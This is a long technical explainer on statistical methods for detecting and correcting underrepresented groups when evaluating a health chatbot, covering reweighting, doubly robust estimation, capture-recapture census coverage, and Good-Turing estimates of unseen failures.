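The two studies of START identified quite different groups as underrepresented. The largest group Lu and Basu described had no dependence on other drugs, while both of ROOT's groups had a history of using them. The studies used different years of treatment records and different outcomes, and they also defined underrepresentation differently. Lu and Basu looked for people who seldom joined the trial, whereas ROOT searches for people who make the estimated effect imprecise. An auditor who reports an underrepresented group should therefore say which definition they used.

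ROOT cannot find a group that is completely absent, because it assumes positivity. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a trial without pregnant participants, whose data cannot show whether pregnancy changes the treatment's effect. ROOT minimises a variance that is summed over trial participants, so a group with no participants adds nothing to it. Parikh and colleagues recommend using the trial's eligibility criteria to remove such groups beforehand. In the chatbot's data, ROOT could flag younger minority-language speakers but not the empty cell.

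### TRACE

Some studies measure how long something takes, such as finding a job, and lose participants along the way, so a group that is large enough at the start may be too small by the end. *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates* (Liu, McGrath and colleagues, 2026) extends ROOT to these studies with a method called TRACE.

The TRACE paper proves that only two factors can inflate the variance without limit: the odds that a person with given characteristics belongs to the target sample rather than the trial, and the inverse of the chance that they are still in the study. TRACE tests leaving a group out, which addresses the first factor, and recalculating the variance as if nobody in the group had dropped out during a particular period, which addresses the second. The problem lies in recruitment if leaving the group out reduces the variance most, and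 in keeping people in the study if undoing the dropout does. In the second case, TRACE also identifies when people left.

In one simulation, two characteristics affected who joined, two affected who dropped out, and six were irrelevant. TRACE found the right groups and periods and ignored the irrelevant characteristics. It was less accurate in a harder simulation, where the underrepresented people had unusual combinations of two characteristics that no single split could isolate.

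Liu and colleagues then applied TRACE to a US trial of job training, with a national sample of eligible adults as the target. Before any exclusions, training raised the chance of finding work within 24 months by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −10.5 to 15.9. TRACE excluded 46.3% of the target population, chiefly people who were better off than most trial participants. The estimate for the rest was 3.4 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 8.6. This interval is 60% narrower but still includes zero, and it applies to only about half of the original population. Dropout mattered little, as TRACE flagged only 98 of 249,096 person-months.

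Each of the chatbot's testers asked one question, so only recruitment could have left a group with too few people. If the company followed testers for six months to see whether the advice helped them, it would also have to check for dropout in each group.

### From treatment effects to error rates

A treatment effect compares two possible outcomes for each person, but a trial observes only one of them. Measuring accuracy is simpler because clinicians can mark every answer, so the formula can omit the terms for treatment assignment. The developer can instead minimise the variance of the chatbot's accuracy after weighting the testers to match the population. ROOT users can supply their own objective, according to the software's manual, *Rashomon Set of Optimal Trees*. The search is general enough that the package's introductory page, *ROOT*, also uses it to choose investments, keeping 96 of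 100 simulated assets and dropping four with high volatility and close ties to the market.

For the chatbot, younger minority-language speakers are 5% of the testers but account for about half of the variance, because each represents three times as many people as the average tester. With all three covered groups, the standard error of the weighted accuracy is 0.90 points. It falls to 0.74 without younger minority-language speakers, and to 0.68 if the 300 older majority-language speakers are also dropped, which leaves only younger majority-language speakers. Choosing the groups with the lowest variance would therefore give a result for only 60% of adults. The company would do better to keep its original target population and use the output to decide where to recruit more testers.

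Minimising variance can also hide a group with few testers. Suppose a group has five testers and the chatbot answers all five correctly. Because their results don't vary, they add little to the estimated variance, and the search may miss the group. Yet a chatbot with a true accuracy of 80% would get all five right about a third of the time. Liu and colleagues defend leaving a rare group unflagged if its outcomes are nearly certain, because a few records are then enough. But five correct answers are too few to show that outcomes are nearly certain, so the developer should keep a minimum count as well.

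### Unusual text and unusual people

All these methods require information about each tester. When a company has only the text that users typed, it can turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It can then pool the embeddings of its test questions and of real questions from its logs, and fit the same kind of model. Regions with a density ratio near zero contain questions that users ask but the test lacks.

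This is a good way to find missing topics and writing styles, but the people who ask unusual questions don't necessarily belong to unusual groups. A 30-year-old majority-language speaker who pastes in a laboratory report may stand out, while an older minority-language speaker who types "headache" in the majority language does not. In the earlier example of monthly use, older minority-language speakers asked 0.8% of all questions. If a detector flagged 5% of all questions, including half of theirs, only 8% of the flagged questions would come from that group, even though the detector would be about ten times as likely to flag their questions as anyone else's.

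Similar problems arise with ordinary survey data. In *Strategies for Rare Population Detection and Sampling*, Lancia and Riccomagno (2024) looked for poorly sampled groups among 707 records from a European survey of living conditions in Liguria, an Italian region. One of their tools was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it. Records it reconstructs badly are unusual, but Lancia and Riccomagno warn that unusual records do not always belong to a well-defined rare population. The survey records at least included 36 answers about each person's circumstances, which a chatbot's logs would lack.

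Dehghankar and Asudeh (2024), in *Mining the Minoria*, address the case where nobody knows which groups to look for or has recorded the characteristics that define them. They search for directions in the data along which the records are heavily skewed, because a minority group may lie in the long tail. They present this as only one possible solution. The method needs at least a few records from the group to form that tail.

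The company can ask the age and language of a sample of the users who wrote the flagged questions, but the logs contain no text from people who never used the chatbot.

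## Post-stratification: what reweighting test results can and cannot repair

The chatbot's raw accuracy of 90.2% is too high partly because the company tested too many younger majority-language speakers. The company can correct this without testing anyone else by averaging the cells' results, weighting each cell by its share of the population. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification because they divide the sample into groups, or strata, after collecting it.

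The accuracy for a whole population, *P*, is a weighted sum of the accuracy in its cells. If *W* is a cell's population share and *μ* is the chatbot's accuracy for everyone in the cell, then, adding over all cells:

*P* = Σ *Wμ*

The company knows *W* from the census. It doesn't know *μ*, only *y*, the accuracy among the people it tested in that cell. Post-stratification puts *y* in place of *μ*, so its error is:

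Σ *Wy* − Σ *Wμ* = Σ *W*(*y* − *μ*)

The error is small if the testers in each cell resemble the cell's other members. Older minority-language speakers have no *y*, so the company can apply the formula only to the other three cells, after dividing their shares by 0.95 so they add up to 100%. The result is the covered mean of 88.4% calculated earlier. Weighting each tester by their cell's population share divided by its share of the test set produces the same figure.

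| Group | Share of covered population | Share of test set | Weight per tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64, majority language | 63.2% | 80% | 0.79 |
| Aged 65 or over, majority language | 21.1% | 15% | 1.40 |
| Aged 18–64, minority language | 15.8% | 5% | 3.16 |

Each younger minority-language speaker now counts four times as much as each younger majority-language speaker. Reweighting removes the 1.8 points of error that came from underrepresentation, but the 88.4% figure applies to only 95% of the country's adults.

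### The assumption inside each cell

Zhang (2018), in *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample*, states that within a cell, being in the data must be uncorrelated with the outcome. This condition is weaker than requiring everyone in the cell to have the same chance of taking part. Some people may even have had no chance, provided the model works equally well for them.

All 300 older majority-language testers came through an online platform, and the chatbot answered 84% of their questions correctly. Suppose that 40% of this group is offline, and that the chatbot would answer 74% of offline people's questions correctly (perhaps typed by a helper). The true accuracy for the cell would be 80%, and post-stratification would overstate accuracy for the whole population by 0.8 points. Although this cell looks well filled, that error is nearly as large as the error from the empty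 cell if accuracy there is 70%.

The company can't test the assumption with the data it used for the estimate. The weighted testers match the census on age and language only because the company chose the weights to make them match. Zhang considers a check with a further characteristic known for the whole population, such as education. If the testers in each cell have the same mix of education as the cell's population, the assumption becomes more plausible, but only if education is related to accuracy. If it is, the company should have used it to define the cells, which would leave nothing to check against. Zhang calls this a dilemma because the best model for the estimate is also the hardest to verify.

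Results for a single group depend on the same assumption. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that when selection has distorted a dataset, comparing a model's performance across subgroups may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how people were selected. The 12-point gap between the chatbot's younger majority-language and minority-language testers may therefore differ from the gap in the population. If the platform's instructions were in the majority language and only the minority-language speakers most fluent in it joined, the real gap is probably larger.

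### Design effect and effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few people's results count for a lot. The design effect measures the loss. With *w* for each tester's weight and *n* for the number of testers, a common approximation is:

design effect = *n* Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)²

For the chatbot this comes to 1.29, and dividing 2,000 by it gives an effective sample size of about 1,547. The approximation assumes that results vary equally in every cell, but they vary most among younger minority-language speakers, who have the largest weights. The standard error is therefore about 0.9 points, rather than the 0.8 that a simple random sample of 1,547 would imply.

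Neither number is affected by the missing 5%, because the formula uses only the weights of people who were tested. The design effect would still be 1.29 if older minority-language speakers made up 40% of the population and the other three cells kept their relative proportions.

Leaving out more people can even increase the effective sample size. If the company dropped its 100 younger minority-language testers and reweighted the other 1,900, the effective sample size would rise from 1,547 to 1,786, while the uncovered share would rise from 5% to 20%.

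Tigre and Souto (2026) use effective sample size in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* to check whether a panel of AI-simulated consumers overlaps with a company's real customers. They advise abandoning the panel if the effective size is below 1% of the actual size and treat anything above 10% as adequate. They warn that the measure can rise misleadingly when the two groups hardly overlap, so they also train a classifier to tell the groups apart and abandon the panel if the classifier's AUC exceeds 0.95. The AUC is the chance that the classifier correctly orders a random pair with one member from each group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

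The chatbot's test set would pass both checks easily. Its effective size is 77% of its actual size, and a classifier that knew everyone's age and language could distinguish testers from the population with an AUC of only 0.61. These checks detect a sample that differs from the population overall, but the absence of one small group barely affects them, so the company still has to count its empty cells.

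### Filling the empty cell

To state an accuracy for all adults, the company has to put some number in the empty cell or leave the cell out.

| Treatment of the empty cell | Accuracy assumed there | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | None | 88.4%, for 95% of adults |
| Borrow from younger minority-language speakers | 80% | 88.0% |
| Borrow from older majority-language speakers | 84% | 88.2% |
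| Add the age and language gaps | 72% | 87.6% |

Dropping the cell is honest if the company names the smaller population that the result covers. If it reports 88.4% for all adults, it assumes that the chatbot is 88.4% accurate for older minority-language speakers, which is higher than its accuracy for either of the groups most like them.

Borrowing 80% assumes that age makes no difference among minority-language speakers, though it makes an 8-point difference among majority-language speakers. Borrowing 84% assumes that language makes no difference among older people. Survey statisticians often merge a sparse cell with a neighbour, which is equivalent. Merging the two minority-language groups gives 88.0%, and merging the two older groups gives 88.2%.

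The 72% in the last row is the 92% for younger majority-language speakers minus 8 points for age and 12 for language. This assumes that the age gap is the same in both languages. The gap might be wider in the minority language if older speakers use a dialect that the model handles poorly. It might be narrower if the age and language gaps have the same cause, such as short, vague questions, because the two effects would then overlap. Even if the assumption is right, the 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, because it combines the sampling errors of three groups.

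A developer can make this last assumption without noticing, because the software would print an accuracy without any sign that a cell was empty. Zhang notes that post-stratification is "infeasible" when a cell is empty, and describes matching the sample to coarser totals instead. For the chatbot, these would be the census totals for age and for language. The only shares for the three filled cells that match both totals are 55%, 25% and 20%, the same shares that raking the test set produced earlier. They give an accuracy of 87.6%. Zhang shows that such an estimate is sound only if the outcome follows a linear model of the characteristics in the totals, which here means that the age and language gaps add up.

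Adding percentage points is only one way to combine the effects of age and language. Among majority-language speakers, being older doubles the chatbot's error rate, from 8% to 16%. Among younger people, speaking the minority language multiplies it by 2.5, from 8% to 20%. If these factors multiply, the error rate in the empty cell is 40%, so accuracy is 60% there and 87.0% overall. If the odds of a correct answer multiply instead, accuracy is 65% in that cell and 87.2% overall.

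The test results fit all of these assumptions equally well, because the assumptions differ only about people the company never tested. Choosing among them requires outside evidence, such as how the same model performs for older speakers of similar languages. A company with no such evidence can report worst-case bounds instead of a single figure.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

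With four cells, the company can make the choice by hand. With hundreds of cells, many with little or no data, analysts often use multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome from people's characteristics, use it to estimate the outcome in every cell, and then average the estimates, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

The regression is multilevel because it treats the cells as related members of a larger family, which lets thin cells draw on the rest. In a simple version, the estimate for a cell is a compromise between the average among its own testers and the regression's prediction. The weight on the cell's own average is:

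*λ* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *v*/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of testers in the cell, *v* is the variance of a single result, and *τ* is how far cells typically lie from the regression's predictions. If *τ* is 5 percentage points, the chatbot's results in the cell get 98% of the weight for younger majority-language speakers, 85% for older majority-language speakers and 61% for younger minority-language speakers. As *n* falls to zero, so does *λ*, and the estimate for an empty cell comes entirely from the regression.

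For a right-or-wrong outcome, analysts usually run the regression on the logarithm of the odds. A regression with separate effects for age and language but no term for their combination would then estimate accuracy in the empty cell at about 65%, not 72%. Adding that term wouldn't help, since no tester belongs to the empty cell. The estimate would depend on the analyst's prior assumption about the term, usually that it is close to zero.

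MRP is more useful when many similar cells contain testers. If the chatbot served ten languages and five age bands, and 49 of the 50 cells had testers, the company could measure how far the results for combinations of age and language usually differ from what age and language predict separately. If the typical difference were 5 points, the company could give the empty cell an estimate with a margin of at least 10 points either way. This estimate still assumes that the empty cell is typical of the others. But a cell that stayed empty while the other 49 filled up probably did so for a reason, and that reason may also affect how well the chatbot works for the people in it.

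A good prediction model can't get around missing coverage, as Wu (2022) explains in *Author's response to comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*. The usual argument for applying a model fitted to participants to everyone else is that people with the same characteristics have the same average outcome whether or not they took part. But that comparison requires at least some participants of every kind. Wu concludes that predictions are "not immune" to bias from undercoverage.

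A partial exception is the method studied in *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (Czerniawska, Chlebicki and colleagues, 2024), which, according to the paper, does not require positivity. The method fits a model to the participants, predicts the outcome for each person in a reference survey, finds the participant with the closest predicted value, and assigns that participant's observed result to the person surveyed. Two people can therefore match even if their characteristics differ. In simulations where some people had no chance of taking part, the method worked well with one exception.

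The method still has conditions other than positivity. It relies on a model of the outcome, and the proof for its standard version assumes that a large enough sample would include people similar to everyone in the survey. Older minority-language speakers violate that assumption if they can't join the platform. Suppose the company's model predicts 72% for them. The closest predicted value among its testers is the 80% for younger minority-language speakers, so the method would use their results and give 88.0%. That figure is one of the options in the table above, and the company would have no more evidence for it than before.

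### Doubly robust estimation

Post-stratification can be seen as a model of who took part or as a model of the outcome. The two models give the same answer when there are only a few cells and each has plenty of data. With many characteristics they can differ, and either can be wrong. Doubly robust estimation, the approach behind the Uruguayan census weights, combines them so that in large samples only one has to be right.

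*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) develops a version for volunteer samples combined with a reference survey. The outcome model predicts a result for everyone in the survey, and the analyst averages these predictions using the survey's weights. The analyst then measures the prediction errors among the volunteers, weights each error by the inverse of that volunteer's estimated chance of taking part, and adds the weighted average error as a correction.

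The chatbot's three covered cells show how one model can correct for the other's error. Suppose the wrong outcome model predicts 90% accuracy for everyone, and the wrong inclusion model gives everyone the same chance of being tested.

| Outcome model | Inclusion model | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 88.4% | 0 | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 90.0% | −1.6 | 88.4% |
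| Right | Wrong | 88.4% | 0 | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90.0% | +0.2 | 90.2% |

When both are wrong, the company is back at its raw figure.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated population of 20,000 people, with 10,000 runs for each setting. They left an important characteristic out of either the inclusion model or the outcome model, but never both. Weighting alone failed when the inclusion model lacked it, and prediction alone failed when the outcome model lacked it. The doubly robust estimate did well in both cases.

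This protection disappears for people who had no chance of taking part. Tigre and Souto give a formula for the bias among people with the same characteristics. Let *t* be their true chance of inclusion, *a* the chance that the inclusion model assigns them, *h* the predicted outcome and *μ* the true average outcome:

bias = (1 − *t*/*a*)(*h* − *μ*)

The first bracket is zero if the inclusion model is right, because *a* then equals *t*, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. But if *t* is zero, the first bracket equals 1 whatever value the inclusion model gives *a*. The whole error in the prediction then remains, because there are no test results from the cell to correct it with. If the company predicts 72% for older minority-language speakers and the truth is 60%, the estimate for that cell is 12 points too high and the estimate for all adults is 0.6 points too high.

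In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues assumed that everyone had some chance of inclusion and set aside the case where some people have none as too complicated. In their 2023 paper on undercoverage, they argue that the usual methods still work in that case if the people who can be reached resemble a random sample of the population, as when researchers recruit volunteers from the contact list of a large probability survey. If a fixed barrier such as lack of internet access excludes people, the analyst can make valid claims only about those it did not exclude, and only if the two groups can be told apart. A doubly robust estimate for the whole population is possible if some members of the reference survey also supply outcomes. For the chatbot, this would require new testing, not just reweighting old results, because some of the survey's older minority-language speakers would have to try it.

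Zhang describes another repair, proposed by Jae Kwang Kim and J. N. K. Rao. It sets aside the members of the reference survey who resemble no participant, then reweights the rest so that their totals match those of the full survey. With the chatbot's age and language totals, the method again gives 87.6%. It assumes that the same linear relationship holds for people who could be reached and people who could not. Zhang writes that for people with zero chance of inclusion, any such extrapolation rests on subjective belief, not evidence.

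### Reweighted annotators and AI judges

AI researchers have begun to apply these methods to the people who label data and rate a model's output. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), Eckman, Ma and colleagues reweight the annotators whose labels a model learns from. Their method, PAIR, calculates post-stratification weights and then copies labels from underrepresented groups until the groups are in proportion.

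The test of PAIR used 3,000 tweets that real annotators had labelled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. These labels were used to simulate a population with equal numbers of two types of annotator, one more inclined than the other to find a tweet offensive. A balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each type. An unbalanced one had six from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, and PAIR corrected the imbalance by using each of those three labels twice.

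For offensive language, models trained on the repaired data were about as well calibrated as those trained on the balanced data, meaning their predicted probabilities were about as close to the share of annotators who objected to each tweet. Models trained on unbalanced data did worse, and the gap grew as the two types of annotator diverged. F1, a score for correct yes-or-no labels, hardly differed between the datasets, so a developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the problem. The repair did not help for hate speech, which was rare in the data, except for some signs of improvement on ambiguous tweets.

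PAIR adjusts training data, but a developer could copy test records in the same way. The chatbot company would use each younger majority-language record once, each older majority-language record twice and each younger minority-language record four times. That makes 2,600 records with an accuracy of 88.3%, which is slightly off because each record has to be used a whole number of times. Treating these records as 2,600 different people would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, when it is really 0.9. Copying also cannot fill the empty cell, because it has no records to copy.

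*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for correcting evaluations in which people rate an AI system's answers. The raters may be younger and better educated than the system's users, and some may refuse to rate disturbing content. The method weights each completed rating by how common that kind of rater and content is in the target population relative to the sample. It then divides that weight by the chance that such a rater finishes the task.

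The outcome model predicts human ratings from the characteristics of the rater and the content, along with a rating from a language model told to answer as a person with the rater's characteristics. The language model's rating is used only as a predictor. If it is a poor one, the correction from human ratings can still bring the estimate closer to the true value, provided that the weights are right. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, the method's confidence intervals continued to contain the true value under more severe sampling bias than existing methods' intervals did.

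Guerdan and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same content alike in the sample and in the target population. Their method also needs raters from every relevant group, because calculating the weight for a group absent from the sample would require dividing by zero. If a group has no raters, its estimate comes from the outcome model and the output of a language model told to imitate that group.

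### Selection on the outcome itself

Reweighting can fail even when every cell has test results. Suppose the chatbot's true accuracy for younger majority-language speakers is 90%, and 22% of those who get a wrong answer find it useless and quit before submitting their session, while everyone who gets a right answer finishes. For every 100 people, the clinicians receive 90 right answers and about 8 wrong ones, so they measure an accuracy of 92%. Weighting by age and language doesn't change this group's 92%.

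Tigre and Souto simulated this problem along with milder ones. Their doubly robust estimator requires a list of everyone invited, including those who never answered. They tested each of five situations under four combinations of right and wrong models, running each pairing 1,000 or 2,000 times.

In the four situations where participation did not depend on the outcome, the bias stayed below 0.03, in the units of the simulated outcome, as long as one model was right. With both models wrong, the bias ranged from 0.06 to 0.27. When only the outcome model was right, confidence intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 88–94% of the time.

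When participation depended on the outcome, the bias was about 0.23 under all four combinations, even with both models specified correctly, and the intervals almost never contained the true value. Both models use only recorded characteristics, so they could not correct for outcome-driven differences in participation among people with identical records.

Tigre and Souto found the same pattern when they deliberately hid real survey answers. One dataset recorded how warmly Americans felt towards the two main political parties on a scale from 0 to 100. The average bias was under 0.03 points when the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded information, but between 5 and 6 points when it depended on the answer itself.

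The method withholds its estimate if anyone's estimated chance of responding is below 0.1%, which happened in 99 of 12,000 attempts. This rule guards against extreme weights but not against selection on the outcome, where estimates passed the check and were badly wrong. The rule can also miss an excluded group if a smooth model gives that group a moderate chance of responding. The logistic regression did this when it predicted 14 older minority-language testers and there were none.

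Survey researchers usually can't find out how people who quit would have answered. An AI developer can sometimes still assess unfinished sessions, because the model's answers were logged before the testers left. If the testers' consent covers those sessions, the company can have clinicians mark those answers too, which would lower the 92% to 90%.

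## Estimating how many people appear on no list

Reweighting needs a population share for every group, but a census may have missed some groups or lacked the question that would identify them. Suppose the chatbot company wants to know how many homeless adults live in the capital, because they may have a phone but no regular doctor. The census missed most of them. A night shelter has a list of 800 homeless adults and a street clinic has a list of 500, and 200 people are on both.

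| | On the clinic's list | Not on the clinic's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the shelter's list | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Not on the shelter's list | 300 | unknown | |
| Total | 500 | | |

Together the lists contain 200 + 600 + 300 = 1,100 people. Dual-system estimation, also called capture-recapture, uses the overlap to estimate how many people are on neither list. The clinic has seen 200 of the shelter's 800 people, or 25%. If people who stay at the shelter are as likely as other homeless adults to have visited the clinic, the clinic has also seen 25% of all homeless adults. Its 500 patients are then 25% of the total, so the estimated total is 2,000, which leaves 900 people on neither list.

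The odds ratio gives the same answer and also shows what happens if the lists are related. With *x* for the number of people on neither list:

odds ratio = (200 × *x*) / (600 × 300), and therefore *x* = 900 × odds ratio

If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and *x* is 900. If the shelter refers its guests to the clinic, being on one list might double the odds of being on the other. The odds ratio is then 2, *x* is 1,800 and the total is 2,900. If the clinic mainly treats people who avoid shelters, the odds ratio might be 0.5, which makes *x* 450 and the total 1,550.

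The two lists fit all three totals equally well. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) says independence cannot be verified from such data, so the design of the lists has to make it plausible. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal dependence either, because it allows only for chance. For the total of 2,000, it is about 190 people in each direction.

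Dependence between lists can be positive, meaning that people on one list are more likely to be on another, or negative, meaning that they are less likely to be. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) reports that positive dependence is common in public health and demography, where it makes estimates too low. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) gives HIV and drug use as cases where being on one list makes people less likely to be on another.

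A third list lets researchers estimate the dependence between pairs of lists, but not a dependence that involves all three at once. *Estimating the Size of Key Populations in Kampala, Uganda* used three sources for sex workers and for men who have sex with men. Errors in data collection ruined the third source for people who inject drugs. The remaining two gave an estimate of 3,892 people (95% confidence interval 3,090 to 5,126). Earlier figures, based on clinic data and counts at known meeting places, were 70 to 80. Even strong dependence between the two lists would be unlikely to explain a difference that large.

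### Other assumptions behind the estimate

*Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) lists five assumptions, including independence. Each can fail for the shelter and the clinic.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The population stays the same between the two lists | People leave the city and others arrive | Too high |
| Being on one list does not affect being on the other | The shelter refers guests to the clinic | Too low |
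| Everyone has the same chance of being on at least one of the lists | Some people avoid both services | Too low |
| The lists contain only members of the population, once each | The clinic records housed patients as homeless | Too high |
| Every person on both lists is matched | Someone gives a different name at each place | Too high |

A few failed matches can change the result considerably. If the company failed to match 20 of the 200 people on both lists, it would count 620 people on the shelter's list alone, 320 on the clinic's alone and 180 on both. The estimate of people on neither list would rise from 900 to about 1,100.

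Unequal chances of being listed distort the estimate even when neither service influences the other. Suppose 1,000 homeless adults each have a 50% chance of being on each list, and another 1,000 each have a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 600 people, with about 260 on both. The formula would then give a total of 1,385 instead of 2,000. Applying it to each half separately would give the correct total of 1,000 for each, but the company would have to know which half each person belonged to. If everyone had the same chance of being on the clinic's list, the total would be right even if their chances of being on the shelter's list varied.

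The estimate also leaves out people who had no chance of being on either list. *Total Error Model for Census 2000* treats these "uncountable persons" as a separate source of error.

### Post-enumeration surveys

Census offices use the same method to check their own work. Soon after the census, they interview people in a random sample of places and look for each person in the census records. This post-enumeration survey serves as the second list, as it did in Uruguay. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by US scientific advisers, gives the formula:

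true total = (people correctly counted in the census × people correctly counted in the survey) / people in both

To keep the two lists independent, the US Census Bureau compiles a new set of addresses for the survey instead of reusing the census's. It has traditionally calculated the total separately for groups such as renters and homeowners, whose chances of being counted differ. More recently it has used logistic regression to account for these differences.

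The survey's results for 2020 appear in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022). A minus sign means the census counted too few people.

| Group | Net error in 2010 | Net error in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
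| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | +1.02% | +1.28% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% |
| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |
| Children under 5 | −0.72% | −2.79% |
| Everyone in the survey's population | +0.01% | −0.24% |

The national error and the error for Pacific Islanders are not statistically different from zero in either year. The 2020 census undercounted renters by 1.48% and overcounted homeowners by 0.43%.

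The national total was nearly right because errors cancelled out. The Census Bureau estimates that the census failed to count 18.8 million people correctly, though it may have included some of them by filling in records for households it could not reach. Duplicates and other mistaken records offset many of the rest. The National Academies report that the census omitted 10.5% of Hispanic people, 10.2% of Black people and 3.5% of non-Hispanic White people. A developer that uses the census for population shares should correct them with the net figures. A developer that draws testers from a list like the census should use the omission figures, because someone else's duplicate record does not give a missing person a chance of selection.

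None of these figures covers nursing homes, college dormitories or remote parts of Alaska, because the survey excluded them, and leaving out nursing homes is a serious omission for a health chatbot.

### How matching errors and dependence distort the census estimates

Dependence between the lists biases the estimate less when both lists are nearly complete. Suppose a census and a survey each independently reach 90% of a group of 1,000 people. Then 810 people are in both, 90 are only in the census, 90 are only in the survey, and 10 are in neither. If the odds ratio were 2 instead of 1, the same three observed counts would imply 20 people in neither and a total of 1,010. That is 1% more, compared with 45% more for the shelter and clinic, but 1% still matters when the undercounts are only 3–6%.

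Matching errors can be just as large, in the opposite direction. If the office failed to match 1% of the 810 people on both lists, it would estimate a total of 1,010 instead of the true 1,000. *Small domain estimation of census coverage* (Elleouet, Graham and colleagues, 2022) analyses New Zealand's 2018 survey, in which statisticians linked 30,397 of 31,600 respondents to a census record and treated the other 1,203 as people the census had missed. If linking had failed for 1% of the people in both the census and the survey, those failures would make up about a quarter of the 1,203. Staff checked every unlinked record by hand to reduce this risk.

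The US survey had more trouble matching people in 2020 than in 2010. The share of respondents whose match remained unresolved rose from 1.9% to 5.6%, and the share of occupied homes without an interview rose from 3.6% to 16.8%. The COVID-19 pandemic delayed some interviews until March 2021, when people had to remember where they had lived on 1 April 2020. The published standard errors account only for sampling error, so the National Academies warn that some undercounts reported as statistically significant may not be.

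Census Bureau evaluations found that a post-enumeration survey had accepted many duplicate census records as correct, which made the undercount look larger than it was. The National Academies date this to 2010 but cite a 2004 book, so they presumably mean the 2000 census.

Dependence is harder to detect because it leaves no unresolved cases. One check is demographic analysis, which estimates the population from births, deaths, migration and health insurance records. For children under 5, its middle estimate of the 2020 undercount was 5.4%, nearly twice the survey's 2.79%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* (2022) attributes the gap to differences in method. Dependence could be part of the reason, since a parent who leaves a baby off the census form may also forget to mention the baby to an interviewer.

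*A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* tests a partial remedy on Australian census data. The researchers simulated a follow-up survey in which nonresponse was related to nonresponse in the census. This severely biased the estimates for subgroups where they had deleted only a small share of records to imitate nonresponse. When they included census nonresponse in their model of who answers the survey, the bias fell by about 90%. The remedy requires a record of who did not answer the first time. A census office often has one because it knows which homes did not reply, but a shelter has no record of people who never came.

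### The Good-Turing estimate

With only one source, a developer can still estimate how often it would produce something new. Suppose the company identifies the language variety, such as a dialect, in 10,000 chatbot conversations and finds 30 varieties that each occur once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of varieties seen once divided by the number of conversations:

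30 / 10,000 = 0.3%

About 0.3% of further conversations from the same source should therefore be in a variety the company has not yet seen. If the company picked one of its 10,000 conversations at random, there would be a 0.3% chance that none of the other 9,999 was in the same variety, because 30 of the 10,000 are each the only one in their variety. The chance is nearly the same for a new conversation compared with all 10,000.

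The 0.3% is a share of conversations. To estimate the number of unseen species, ecologists often use a lower bound devised by the statistician Anne Chao, which can also be applied to varieties. It is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If 30 varieties occur once and 10 occur twice, the bound is 30² / (2 × 10), so at least about 45 varieties remain unseen.

Both estimates cover only what the source could supply. The chatbot's test had 1,600, 300, 100 and 0 people in its four cells. No cell contains exactly one person, so the Good-Turing estimate of unseen groups is 0%. That may be a good prediction of whom the same platform would supply next, but it is a very bad estimate of the 5% of the country's adults whom the test missed.

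The conversations must also be independent. If one user wrote 50 of them, the company should count that user once. Labelling errors can also raise the estimate. For example, a program that labels ten misspelt messages as ten rare dialects adds 0.1 points.

The result also depends on how finely the company separates the varieties. If it grouped the dialects into languages and only two languages occurred once, the estimate would fall to 0.02%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found the same effect when sampling units of prompts. How finely the researchers separated the units, not the task, determined whether new ones stopped appearing.

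### Published uses in software and AI testing

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the Good-Turing estimate to software testing in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They treat each tester's encounter with a defect as a draw, and use the share of defects seen once to decide whether the software is ready for release. They call the result a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of samples.

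Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, asked when an AI developer can stop looking for new kinds of failure. A developer who recalculates an ordinary estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks low enough will tend to stop during a lucky run. They developed a bound that a developer can rely on in a single test. It holds at every step simultaneously with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, so the developer can check it as often as they like.

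The method was tested on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been sorted into 538 categories. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. A version that used cheap automated labels and checked only some of them needed only 896 reliable labels, but it needed 8,943 sessions.

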